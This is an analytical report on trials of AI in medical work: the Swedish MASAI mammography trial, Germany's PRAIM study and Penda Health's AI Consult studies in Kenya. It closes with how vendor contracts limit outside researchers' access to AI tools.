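The scribe trials measured doctors' time and burnout, but a trial in southern Sweden came closer to measuring patients' health. It randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to have their mammograms (X-rays of the breast) read with or without a commercial AI tool, then counted the cancers that appeared over the next two years.

### Two radiologists, or one with Transpara

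European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every screening mammogram, because one alone misses more cancers. A meta-analysis cited by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (2023) found that the second reading detects about 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women. In the region around Malmö, the second radiologist can see the first one's decision, and difficult cases go to a consensus meeting. The clinic there recalls about 2% of women for further tests and finds cancer in about five per 1,000. Radiologists therefore spend nearly all their double reading confirming that normal images are normal, and many countries have too few breast radiologists.

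Transpara, made by the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical, gives each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. In the MASAI trial, one radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. On examinations scoring 8 or more, the software marked suspicious areas, which the radiologists looked at only after reading the images without the marks. It also flagged the riskiest 1% of examinations, and the radiologists were told to recall those women unless the finding was obviously a false alarm.

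The control group had the usual double reading without AI, so MASAI compares two ways of organising the work. It can't show how much of any difference between them comes from the scores, the marks or the instructions about the riskiest 1%.

### Who took part and who paid

Kristina Lång, a breast radiologist at Lund University, led the MASAI trial, which enrolled 105,934 women at four screening sites between April 2021 and December 2022. The hospital's image archive randomly assigned each examination to a group after staff had taken the images, so neither those staff nor the women knew which group it was in. Unlike the scribe trials, which depended on doctors willing to take part, MASAI included almost everyone who came for screening: only 127 of the first 80,160 women opted out.

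Sixteen radiologists at one unit read the images. Before each session they rolled a die to decide which group's images to read, so the same people read images from both groups. They knew which group they were reading because they could see the AI scores.

The Swedish Cancer Society, Sweden's regional cancer centres and the government paid for the trial, and Lång and colleagues state that the funders had no role in its design or analysis. ScreenPoint provided technical support. The only link to the company declared in the first paper is a research agreement with Norway's screening programme, which one of the researchers heads. The registry posted the plan, *Mammography Screening With Artificial Intelligence (MASAI)* (2021), three days before the first woman took part. It already included the primary outcome and the result that would count as success.

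### Safety and reading workload

Having only one radiologist read most examinations risked missing cancers, so the team planned a safety check after 80,000 women and could have stopped the trial if the AI group's detection rate had fallen to 3 per 1,000. Radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group (confidence interval 5.4 to 6.9) and 5.1 in the control group (4.4 to 5.8). The p-value was .052, so at this stage the increase could still have been due to chance. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, rightly treats the result as evidence that detection had not declined.

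The AI group needed 46,345 readings, including those at consensus meetings, and the control group 83,231:

(83,231 − 46,345) ÷ 83,231 = 44.3% fewer readings

The team did not measure time. At 50 examinations an hour, it estimated, the difference would be 4.6 months of work for one radiologist.

Radiologists found 244 cancers in the AI group, 208 of them among the 2,875 examinations that scored 10. They found only six among the 30,464 that scored 7 or less, or about one for every 5,000 examinations. A single radiologist read each of these low-scoring examinations after being told that the risk was low, and any cancers missed would have come to light later, so the count of six doesn't show that these examinations can safely go unread.

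### Cancers detected

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported cancer detection for all the women in the trial. The rates below for recalls, false alarms and the two types of cancer are calculated from the paper's counts.

| Per 1,000 women | AI group | Control group | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected | 6.4 | 5.0 | 1.29 (1.09 to 1.51) |
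| Invasive cancers | 5.1 | 4.1 | 1.24 (1.04 to 1.48) |
| In situ cancers | 1.3 | 0.9 | 1.51 (1.03 to 2.19) |
| Recalls | 20.9 | 19.4 | 1.08 (0.99 to 1.17) |
| False alarms | 14.6 | 14.5 | 1.01 (0.91 to 1.11) |

This time, chance is unlikely to explain the extra cancers. The confidence interval for the detection rate was 5.7 to 7.1 per 1,000 in the AI group and 4.4 to 5.6 in the control group. Radiologists recalled 83 more women in the AI group and found 76 more cancers, so nearly all the additional recalls were of women who had cancer. The workload was 44.2% lower in the AI group, almost the same reduction as in the safety check.

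### Earlier detection or overdiagnosis

Finding more cancers helps only the women whose cancers would otherwise have harmed them. Some cancers grow so slowly that a woman would die of something else without ever noticing them. Finding one of these is called overdiagnosis, and it can lead to surgery, radiotherapy and years of worry for no benefit. Nobody can tell from a single patient's diagnosis whether she was overdiagnosed.

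In situ cancers, which have not spread beyond the tissue where they began, cause the most concern, especially low-grade ones. The AI group had 23 more in situ cancers than the control group. Reassuringly, about half of the increase was in the highest grade and none was in the lowest. Older computer-aided detection software had a worse record. In one study cited by Lång and colleagues, detection of in situ cancers rose by 34% after clinics introduced the software, though this could have been chance, and there was no matching rise in invasive cancers.

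The other 53 extra cancers were invasive, and most of the increase was in small tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes. One would expect more such tumours from both earlier detection and overdiagnosis, so *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper from July 2026, goes too far in taking the increase to suggest "a genuine clinical benefit rather than overdiagnosis".

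Interval cancers provide better evidence of whether the extra cancers found in the AI group were dangerous. These are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. They tend to have a worse prognosis than cancers found at screening. If the extra cancers were dangerous ones caught early, some would otherwise have become interval cancers, so the AI group should have fewer interval cancers. If the extra cancers were all harmless, finding them should not change the number of interval cancers.

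### Interval cancers and the 20% margin

The interval cancer rate was the primary outcome, and Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, published it in January. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group (confidence interval 1.23 to 1.92) and 1.76 in the control group (1.42 to 2.15):

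1.55 ÷ 1.76 = 0.88

The confidence interval for this ratio runs from 0.65 to 1.18, so the true effect could range from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more.

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, designed to show that a new method is not worse than the old one by more than a chosen margin. This makes sense when the new method has another advantage, in this case less work for radiologists. The MASAI team set the margin at 20% more interval cancers, or a ratio of 1.20. The researchers' conclusion depended on where the whole confidence interval fell. The other intervals in this table are invented for comparison.

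| Confidence interval for the ratio | Conclusion with a 20% margin |
|---|---|
| 0.70 to 0.95 | AI-supported reading is better |
| 0.65 to 1.18 (MASAI) | It is not more than 20% worse, and may be better |
| 0.80 to 1.30 | Inconclusive |
| 1.25 to 1.60 | It is more than 20% worse |

MASAI narrowly met its standard. Its confidence interval rules out an increase in interval cancers of more than 18%, or about 32 additional cases per 100,000 women. This is a stronger result than that of the Manchester trial of Draft One, which only failed to find a difference.

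The trial could have shown that AI-supported reading was better only if the whole confidence interval had been below 1. For that claim, the registered plan separately required a reduction that was both statistically and clinically significant, which the trial did not find.

The margin is a judgement about how many extra interval cancers would be acceptable in return for less work. With a margin of 10%, the same data would not have shown non-inferiority. But the team chose 20% before enrolling anyone, so it can't have picked the number to fit the result.

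ScreenPoint Medical reported the result differently. The headline of its *MASAI RCT* (2026) gives a 12% reduction in the interval cancer rate "using Transpara", and the text adds a 27% reduction in aggressive cancers. Both percentages match the trial's figures. But the 12% could easily be chance, and the 27% comes from 43 cancers against 59, with a confidence interval from roughly 51% fewer to 8% more. Gommers and colleagues report that comparison only descriptively. The outside radiologist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) also treated the 12% as an improvement, calling it clinically relevant.

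### What the interval cancers add

Gommers and colleagues did find a significant improvement in sensitivity, which was 80.5% in the AI group (76.4% to 84.2%) and 73.8% in the control group (68.9% to 78.3%). The rates imply 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the control group, so the calculation is:

338 ÷ (338 + 82) = 80.5%

262 ÷ (262 + 93) = 73.8%

Sensitivity calculated this way goes up whenever radiologists find more cancers, even harmless ones. If the AI group had also had 93 interval cancers, its sensitivity would still have been 78.4%. More than two thirds of the improvement therefore comes from the extra detections, so the higher sensitivity can't show whether those extra cancers were overdiagnosed.

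By the end of follow-up, doctors had diagnosed 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the control group. Random assignment should have given two groups of this size about the same number of cancers to begin with. Some of the 65 extra cancers may be due to chance. The rest must be cancers that the control group's next screening would find, or cancers that would never have caused harm. If they are mostly the first kind, the control group should catch up at the next round, which the published results don't cover.

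A fall of around 12% in interval cancers would be plausible, because in earlier studies 20% to 30% of them already looked highly suspicious on the previous mammogram, and a more careful reading could have caught some. But finding more cancers doesn't guarantee fewer interval cancers. Lång and colleagues point to tomosynthesis, a form of three-dimensional mammography, which finds more cancers than ordinary mammography but has not convincingly reduced interval cancers.

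### Objections and replies

All the readings took place at one Swedish unit, with one make of X-ray machine and one AI system. Fourteen of the 16 radiologists had more than five years' experience in breast imaging, and no one with less than two years could read alone. The researchers acknowledge these limits. They argue that differences between AI systems probably matter less than differences between radiologists, but this makes the radiologists' experience a greater concern. MASAI can't show whether a clinic with many beginners would miss more when only one of them reads each image, or would benefit more from the software's marks. The team also collected no data on race or ethnicity.

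The software has also changed since 2021. A Norwegian study, *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, compared version 1.7, which MASAI used, with version 2.1 on old mammograms. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers the share was almost the same (44.5% and 45.0%), so there is little reason to expect the update to prevent many more of them. Lång's team planned to store the trial's mammograms so that researchers could run later versions on them.

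MASAI has no data on deaths. Lång told Live Science, in *'A second set of eyes'*, that the interval cancer rate is "a very good surrogate measure of breast cancer mortality", and that lowering it would probably help patients. That is a reasonable argument for choosing this outcome, since differences in mortality would take much longer to appear, but MASAI has not established that the rate fell. The result does support the view that cutting the readings by 44% is unlikely to have caused many deaths. The researchers also planned a study of cost-effectiveness, which matters because the money saved through fewer hours of work has to cover the price of the software.

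### The German study in which radiologists chose

PRAIM was a much larger study, but it was not randomized. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on 461,818 women screened at 12 German sites, where 119 radiologists could use the AI product Vara. Some of the researchers work for Vara's maker. Two radiologists still read every mammogram. Vara tagged the least suspicious examinations as normal and showed a warning if a radiologist was about to clear one it had rated highly suspicious.

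The radiologists decided for each examination whether to use Vara, and they could see the "normal" tags before deciding. Some read the tagged examinations in Vara and switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because Vara at first lacked a zoom function they wanted. The AI group therefore received too many easy cases. The radiologists told the team about this during the study. The team called the bias severe and had to change its analysis plan.

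The new analysis gave more weight to examinations that were about equally likely to end up in either group, judging by who read them and whether Vara had tagged them as normal. The correction made a large difference:

| Per 1,000 women | AI group | Control group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected, raw | 6.4 | 6.0 | 8% more |
| Cancers detected, weighted | 6.7 | 5.7 | 17.6% more (5.7% to 30.8%) |
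| Recalls, raw | 44.5 | 38.4 | 16% more |
| Recalls, weighted | 37.4 | 38.3 | 2.5% fewer (6.5% fewer to 1.7% more) |

The weighting more than doubled the estimated gain in detection and turned an increase in recalls into a slight decrease. It may well be right, since Eisemann and colleagues tested it on simulated data and got similar results with other methods. More directly, radiologists found 204 cancers after accepting warnings from Vara, or 0.8 per 1,000 women in the AI group. This is close to the weighted difference of 1.0, though the second radiologist might have caught some of these cancers anyway. But the weighted result still depends on whether the team identified everything that influenced the radiologists' choices. MASAI needed no such correction because a computer assigned the women to groups.

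PRAIM covers far more clinics, radiologists and makes of mammography machine than MASAI, which makes it less likely that the Swedish gain in detection was specific to one unit. Overdiagnosis is a bigger worry in the German results because in situ cancers made up about 0.6 of the 1.0 extra cancers per 1,000 women, compared with less than a third in MASAI, and the increase in invasive cancers could have been due to chance. Eisemann and colleagues had no figures on interval cancers and expected to need two to three years of follow-up to get them.

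### Other trials

*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review from September 2026, compares MASAI with two studies that used AI differently. In ScreenTrustCAD, AI replaced one of the two radiologists, and detection was 4% higher (from no change to 9% higher). In AI-STREAM, a Korean study in a programme where only one radiologist reads each mammogram, detection was 13.8% higher with AI support. The review pools the three results but advises against using the combined figure, because the studies addressed different questions.

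In November 2026 England launched a £10 million trial that is due to include nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world's largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that the trial, called EDITH, has begun recruiting. Yesil's *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial* (2026) says it will test whether AI can replace the second radiologist. In MASAI, two radiologists still read the examinations with the highest risk score.

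## A company study and a randomized trial of AI Consult in Kenya

In Kenya, researchers have tested whether patients do better when an LLM checks what a clinician enters during an ordinary visit. The tool, AI Consult, was built for Penda Health, a social enterprise whose 16 private clinics in and around Nairobi receive about 400,000 visits a year.

Kenya has few doctors, so clinical officers, who train for three years and then work under supervision for one, provide much of the primary care. They diagnose and prescribe on their own. In NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, clinical officer Vyonne Njeri describes seeing a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. She thought he had a cold. A yellow alert prompted her to check his heart because it was beating fast, and she heard a sign of a heart defect that a specialist later confirmed.

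### How the alerts work

Penda's first version, introduced in February 2024, gave advice only when a clinician pressed a button. The version in the two studies below runs in the background. When a clinician fills in part of the record (such as the patient's complaint, the diagnosis or the medicines) and moves on, the software sends the entries, without the patient's name, to OpenAI's GPT-4o. Penda's instructions to the LLM include summaries of clinical guidelines and examples of what should get each colour.

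A green tick means the LLM flagged no concerns. A yellow bell is an alert that the clinician can open or ignore. A red pop-up is an alert that the clinician has to acknowledge before continuing, but they don't have to change anything.

Penda first tried running the checks when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then, clinicians had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back, according to Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*.

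### The study by Penda and OpenAI

Korom and colleagues' paper is the company study. OpenAI paid for it, and 17 of the 18 researchers worked for OpenAI or Penda. They call it a quality improvement study, but chance did decide who got the tool. Penda randomly gave it to half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics from 30 January to 18 April 2025. The analysis covered about 39,600 visits. (The headline figure of 39,849 seems to come from two swapped digits in the size of the AI group.)

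OpenAI selected 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, to grade the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits. The physicians did not know that the study involved an AI tool. They scored the history, tests, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error. Clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (confidence interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%). Adjusting for differences between clinicians and clinics hardly changed either figure.

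These are relative reductions. Korom and colleagues also report that clinicians would need to use the tool in 13.9 visits to avoid one treatment error, which makes it possible to work out the underlying rates:

1 ÷ 13.9 = 7.2 percentage points fewer visits with a treatment error

7.2 ÷ 0.127 = 57% of visits with an error without AI, and so about 49% with it

By the same calculation, the rate of diagnostic errors fell from about 35% to 29%. The graders evidently had high standards, since they found fault with the treatment in more than half of ordinary visits.

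The graders also often disagreed. Their kappa was 0.22 on whether a visit contained a treatment error, compared with 0.77 for the graders of the legal research tools. Random disagreement would tend to hide a real difference rather than create a false one. A bigger concern is that the graders saw only the records. Clinicians with AI Consult wrote longer notes, and a diagnosis may look sounder when the notes give more support for it.

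The 16% and 13% reductions also reflect Penda's efforts to get clinicians to respond to the software's alerts. They come from the last seven weeks of the study. In the first month, the estimated reductions were only 6% and 4%, and both could have been due to chance. Penda saw that clinicians were ignoring many red alerts, so it introduced coaching, appointed enthusiasts at each clinic to encourage colleagues, and showed clinicians how they ranked on dealing with red alerts. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert then fell to 20% in the AI group but stayed around 40% in the other group, whose alerts the software recorded but did not display. Another clinic that bought only the software might get results closer to those of the first month.

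Patients did not clearly benefit. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of those in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better. That difference could easily be due to chance, and Penda had answers for fewer than 40% of visits. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) put the findings on errors in its headline but reported this result further down. It also said that Penda was already running a randomized trial to measure the effect on patients.

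### The trial in the same clinics

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues reported the cluster-randomized trial in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, published in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026. In the trial, 52 clinical officers got AI Consult and 51 used the same record system without it. All of an officer's patients belonged to that officer's group, because an officer who learned something from an alert would probably remember it when treating the next patient. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between 22 April and 16 July 2025.

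The primary outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. Treatment counted as a failure if the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a hospital or emergency department, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis, an inappropriate prescription or death. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and six Kenyan family physicians decided which events counted as failures. None of the patients, callers or physicians knew who had used AI. Follow-up was far more complete than in the company study, with only 90 patients lost.

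The Gates Foundation funded the trial, and PATH, a global health nonprofit, sponsored it. OpenAI had no role in the design or analysis, though it had given Penda computing credits and technical advice for developing the tool. Robert Korom and Sarah Kiptinness, who led the company study, helped design the trial and hold stock options in Penda. Korom and another Penda employee also handled the software and helped extract the data. Researchers from outside Penda did the formal analysis, so the trial was more independent than the company study, though not fully independent.

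In January 2026, the Gates Foundation partnered with OpenAI to commit $50 million to AI in 1,000 African clinics, according to OpenAI's *Horizon 1000* (2026). The researchers had already submitted their paper by then.

### More failures but a lower odds ratio

The team analysed 9,347 patients after excluding those lost to follow-up and those who had seen more than one officer. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0%). The main analysis nevertheless gave an adjusted odds ratio of 0.77 in favour of AI (confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08).

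The odds of failure are the number of patients for whom treatment failed divided by the number for whom it did not. An odds ratio divides the odds in one group by the odds in the other, so a value below 1 means lower odds of failure with AI. From the raw counts:

odds with AI = 102 ÷ 4,591 = 0.0222

odds without AI = 94 ÷ 4,560 = 0.0206

crude odds ratio = 0.0222 ÷ 0.0206 = 1.08

The crude ratio compares all the AI patients with all the control patients, regardless of clinic. But the groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. The Zimmerman clinic had 1,088 AI patients and 401 control patients, while Pipeline had 90 and 585. If patients at Zimmerman were more likely to have a treatment failure for reasons unrelated to AI, such as being sicker, the crude ratio would make the AI group look worse.

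Agweyu and colleagues do not give the number of failures at each clinic, so the table combines the real enrolment at these two clinics with invented failure counts to show how the direction can reverse.

| Clinic | Failures without AI | Failures with AI | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zimmerman | 16 of 401 (4.0%) | 33 of 1,088 (3.0%) | 0.75 |
| Pipeline | 8 of 585 (1.4%) | 1 of 90 (1.1%) | 0.81 |
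| Both together | 24 of 986 (2.4%) | 34 of 1,178 (2.9%) | 1.19 |

In this example, patients in the AI group do better at each clinic but worse overall, because most of them went to the clinic with the higher failure rate. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. An adjusted odds ratio avoids it by in effect comparing patients within the same clinic and then combining the comparisons.

The trial's model also allowed for differences between officers, so one busy officer with many failures would count for less than in the raw totals. The published figures don't show how much of the reversal comes from the clinics and how much from the officers.

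The adjusted figure is the better estimate, because differences due to where patients live should not be attributed to the software. But it is based on only 196 failures, fewer than two per officer. When the team also adjusted for factors such as the patient's age and the time of the visit, the ratio was 0.72 (0.50 to 1.03). Both intervals include 1, so neither result is statistically significant.

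In absolute terms, the model's estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. NPR reported "a 23% decrease in treatment failures", which is the adjusted ratio of 0.77 expressed as a percentage. It said the decrease was not statistically significant, but listeners could not tell from the report that the AI group had more failures in the raw count.

The estimates for individual clinics favoured AI at 14 of 16 clinics. These are not 14 independent confirmations, because the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average, and does so strongly when a clinic has few failures.

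### Better notes and half-followed advice

AI Consult had a clearer effect on process outcomes. The six physicians reviewed 2,000 visits and rated the AI group better on diagnoses (odds ratio 1.74, 1.28 to 2.36), treatment plans (1.71, 1.25 to 2.34) and completeness of notes (1.68, 1.24 to 2.27).

An odds ratio of 1.74 means that the odds of an appropriate diagnosis were 74% higher with AI, not that there were 74% more appropriate diagnoses. Odds and percentages are almost the same for rare outcomes, like treatment failure, but differ a lot for common ones. If 70% of diagnoses were appropriate without AI, the odds would be 70 ÷ 30 = 2.33. Multiplying by 1.74 gives 4.06, which means about 80% would be appropriate with AI.

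These ratings may also overstate the change in care. Officers could copy the LLM's suggestions into the record, so some notes may have been rated higher even though the patients received the same treatment. The more specific measures showed little improvement, with no significant difference in the correct use of antibiotics for fever, the misuse of malaria drugs, or the detection of high blood pressure in adults or malnutrition in children. Some of these comparisons involved few patients, so they could have missed a modest benefit. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient, more than the four cents the LLM cost, though the team did this analysis after the fact.

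The physicians also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. They rated the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 cases, neutral in 40, and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42. Officers followed it fully in 195 cases, partly in 573, and not at all in 232. The physicians thought the officer's decision about whether to follow the advice was unjustified in 716 cases. Since only 232 decisions were outright rejections, officers had followed at least some of the advice in at least 484 of the unjustified cases. Many officers seem to have acted on the part of an alert that they found convenient or agreed with.

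*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), an earlier review of the button-operated version, found a more worrying pattern. A panel of physicians examined 1,469 visits from 2024. In 62% of them, clinicians changed nothing after reading the advice. The panel judged 115 of the LLM's responses (7.8%) potentially harmful, and clinicians at least partly adopted that advice in 67 of these cases (58%). They took up helpful advice only 22% of the time.

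When the team looked again at the most serious cases, most involved the LLM endorsing or failing to correct a mistake that was already in the clinician's notes. A clinician "follows" such advice by doing nothing, whereas following a correction takes work and means admitting an error, so clinicians may not have been drawn to the bad advice itself. Follow-up reviews found that none of the harmful advice had led to a bad outcome for a patient.

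### Why fewer errors need not mean fewer failures

Many people who visit a clinic like Penda's get better whatever the clinician does. In the company study, graders found treatment errors in more than half of the control group's visits, yet fewer than 5% of the patients who answered said they were not feeling better eight days later. Even much better reasoning may change outcomes very little when conditions clear up by themselves. Alastair Denniston, one of the trial's researchers, makes a similar point in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*.

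A rough calculation shows how little. Suppose treatment errors cause half of all failures, and AI Consult prevents 13% of those errors, as in the company study. With 20 failures per 1,000 patients, it would prevent:

20 × 0.5 × 0.13 = 1.3 failures per 1,000 patients

Even if errors caused every failure, the reduction would be only 2.6. Both figures are well inside the trial's range of 13 fewer to one more, so the trial does not contradict the company's 13%. The calculation also suggests that the trial's central estimate of five fewer may be too high, unless the tool is especially good at preventing the most dangerous errors.

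Some benefits would also take longer than 14 days to appear. Untreated high blood pressure does its damage over years. If Njeri had sent the baby with the heart defect home, his cold might have cleared up within two weeks, and he could have counted as a success.

Patients' behaviour can also be a poor guide to the quality of care. Korom and colleagues found that 7.9% of patients who received inappropriate medicines sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate ones. Patients may be more satisfied when they leave with the antibiotic they wanted. An alert that stops an unnecessary prescription could therefore lead a few more patients to seek care elsewhere, which might look like a failure.

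### No useful effect or one too small to detect

The trial's results are compatible with AI Consult not improving patients' short-term health, or with a modest benefit. The raw failure rates were almost the same, patients were equally satisfied, and the specific measures of care barely changed. But the team designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, and reliably detecting modest differences in hospitalizations and deaths would take more than 100,000 patients.

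Agweyu and colleagues attribute the imprecision partly to fewer failures than expected. But the control group's failure rate was 2%, as they had planned for, while the effect was smaller than they had planned for.

Two features of the trial probably reduced the effect it measured. It lacked the extra incentives to use the tool that Penda had introduced a few weeks earlier. It also began four days after the company study ended, in the same network, so unless Penda's officers stayed in their old groups, many in the control group had just spent weeks using AI Consult. Korom and colleagues found that clinicians learned from the alerts, since the share of visits that initially triggered a red alert fell from 45% to 35% in the AI group. Officers who kept those habits after losing the tool would have narrowed the gap between the trial groups.

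A small benefit seems more likely than none, given the better-rated decisions and the direction of the adjusted result, but a health ministry could not rely on it. The evidence against serious harm is stronger. The AI group had 14 deaths or hospitalizations and the control group had 17. Reviewers linked none of them to the tool, but these numbers are too small to rule out rare harms. The interval for treatment failure rules out an increase in the odds of more than 8%. That is tighter than the 20% margin in MASAI, although this trial set no margin in advance.

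OpenAI's *How Dr. Rebecca Soskin Hicks is helping patients navigate care between visits* (2026), published nearly six weeks after the trial, repeats the earlier figures of 16% and 13% without mentioning the trial's result. Bilal Mateen of PATH, the trial's senior researcher, called the trial's findings "reassuring but also sobering". He told NPR that he was working to bring the tool to health systems around the world.

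Both studies tested GPT-4o, which is now far behind the best models. OpenAI argued in 2025 that "model performance is no longer the limiting factor", and the red alerts partly support this. More than nine in ten contained sound advice, but officers fully followed only one in five. A better model can't help much when people ignore its advice, but it could help with the problems that GPT-4o missed. In the company study, graders found diagnostic errors in 20.5% of visits where the last diagnosis check was green, and treatment errors in 33.6% of visits where the last treatment check was green.

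## How outside researchers get access and what stops them

The trial in Kenya depended on Penda Health giving outside researchers access to its clinics and records. Few vendors or customers allow that much access. Evaluators who see less can answer fewer questions, and the terms of access sometimes determine whether their results are published.

### Four routes to a deployed tool

| Route | What researchers can see | Who can end access | Who can hold up publication |
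|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary subscription | The tool's answers | The vendor | Nobody in advance, though the vendor may allege a breach of contract |
| Employer that uses the tool | Work records, usage logs and sometimes outcomes | The employer or the vendor | The employer, and the vendor if its contract allows |
| Agreement with the vendor | Whatever the vendor agrees to show | The vendor | The vendor, unless the agreement rules it out |
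| Legal power | The files that the law covers | A court or the legislature | The public body that receives the files |

Researchers who rely on a subscription have the most freedom to publish but get the least information. The Stanford team could grade the legal tools' answers, once Thomson Reuters had given it access to the right tool, but it couldn't see how lawyers used them.

Most studies of the work itself relied on an employer for access. UCLA and the Manchester police, for example, had their own logs of how long their staff took to do tasks. But an employer, like a vendor, may dislike the results, and its contract with the vendor can bind the researchers. Contract terms kept the Veterans Health Administration team that compared 11 AI scribes from interpreting the results for individual vendors.

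Employers can't always share a login with outside researchers. Thomson Reuters' *General Terms and Conditions* (2023) forbid customers to let third parties use its products. LexisNexis' *General Terms and Conditions* (2026) let contractors use its products only for work they do exclusively for the subscriber. A law firm that wanted a professor to test either company's products would need the vendor's permission, or would have to have its own lawyers enter the questions.

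Agreements with vendors are hard to judge from outside. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that at the companies that build the most capable general models, each deal has its own contract, the public rarely sees the terms, and the company can influence the timing, scope and publication of the assessment.

The Vals reports on legal AI are an exception, because the vendors' right to withdraw is public. Legaltech Hub's *Vals AI Releases Benchmarking Report Assessing Capabilities of Top Legal GenAI Platforms* reported that Harvey used that right to leave a task about EDGAR, the US database of company filings. That left only Oliver, from the startup Vecflow. Law360's *Harvey Leads In Benchmarking Study Against Human Lawyers* then described Oliver as the only tool to opt into that task, so its readers would not have known that Harvey had entered and withdrawn.

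When the law grants access, the vendor can't refuse it, but few laws grant access directly to researchers. Ontario's auditor general could examine the province's approval of AI scribes because the office has the power to audit the government. California's law on AI-drafted police reports gives researchers no such power.

Public buyers publish some of their contracts. One from the City of Santa Ana lets Axon restrict a Draft One user who generates more than 300 reports a month for two months in a row. This could stop a researcher who wanted to run thousands of recordings through one account, but it wouldn't affect a field trial like Manchester's, with about nine reports per officer.

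### What the contracts allow

Some software licences forbid customers to publish benchmark results, a practice best known from database companies. LexisNexis, Thomson Reuters and OpenEvidence do not mention benchmarking in their lists of prohibited uses, but several other clauses in their terms could have much the same effect.

The first obstacle is getting an account. OpenEvidence requires a National Provider Identifier, which US healthcare providers have, according to the App Store's *OpenEvidence* listing. UBC Wiki's *Open Evidence* page says its librarian author could not use the tool in 2026 for lack of a medical licence. OpenEvidence's *Network Terms of Use* (2025) also forbid users to share their passwords, so a statistician can't borrow a colleague's account and a doctor on the team has to enter every question. By contrast, EBSCO's *Terms of Use for DynaMed, DynaMedex, Dynamic Health,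 DynaMed Decisions* name researchers among the intended users of its clinical references, provided they don't use them for diagnosis.

Once inside, researchers usually have to work by hand. LexisNexis bans scripts and AI agents unless it has agreed in writing, and OpenEvidence bans scripts and bots on its website. Thomson Reuters requires permission for automatic downloads and connections to other software. The fifty-state test of legal tools used 1,647 questions. Pasting that many by hand, at two minutes each, would take:

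1,647 × 2 ÷ 60 = 55 hours per tool

Checking whether the tool gives the same answer twice would double that.

LexisNexis also restricts the use of LLMs to grade answers. Subscribers may put its materials into an outside AI tool only for incidental use, and only if the tool neither stores the text nor trains on it. The company excludes "systematic" use, which it defines as repeated use within a set workflow. Having an LLM check hundreds of answers against the full text of the cases they cite would probably count as systematic use.

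The terms are less clear about publishing results. Under Thomson Reuters' 2023 terms, "performance information" derived from a customer's use belongs to the company, and customers may not publish the company's property. Taken literally, that covers an accuracy rate. But under its *Product Specific Terms for Legal Products and Services with AI Functionality* (2026), the customer owns the AI's output, except for any Thomson Reuters content in it. A researcher who collected 202 answers might therefore own them but not the percentage that were wrong. The company's *Customer Contracting Hub* lists the US general terms as updated on 1 September 2026, so the 2023 clause may have changed.

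OpenEvidence does not let website users post its content on other sites without permission. Its *API Terms of Service* (2024), which cover access through other software, give customers ownership of the answers. The API is therefore a much better choice for a team that wants to publish every answer for others to check.

Testers also reveal their questions to the vendor. OpenEvidence may use API customers' questions and answers to improve its service unless they opt out. Thomson Reuters promises not to train generative models on users' prompts without separate agreement, but it may use them to evaluate its products. Once a vendor has received a private set of questions, a better score on the same set a year later would be weaker evidence of general improvement.

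Thomson Reuters' *AI Usage Policy* (2026) bars users from circumventing safeguards or prompting the tool to break its rules. Users can still ask ordinary legal questions and, presumably, questions with false premises like those Stanford used.

Vendors can enforce most of these terms without going to court. OpenEvidence may disable an account without notice for "suspicious or potentially threatening behavior", and several hundred exam questions from one doctor in an evening might look suspicious. It's unclear how often vendors use such powers against researchers. Both legal vendors responded to the Stanford study by publicly disputing its methods. Still, the terms give a university lawyer reason to advise against a study before it starts, and studies dropped at that stage leave no record.

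### What each kind of access can settle

Researchers can type questions into a product to test what professionals see, including its search functions and formatting. This is enough to find out how often a legal tool cites a case that doesn't support the point it is cited for. An API makes it practical to ask thousands of questions and repeat each one, but it may leave out parts of the product.

Adan and colleagues cite a standard under which outside evaluators must at least be able to send a model open-ended queries. Ideally, they would also have access to the model's internal workings. They also need enough computing power and time to explore what they find.

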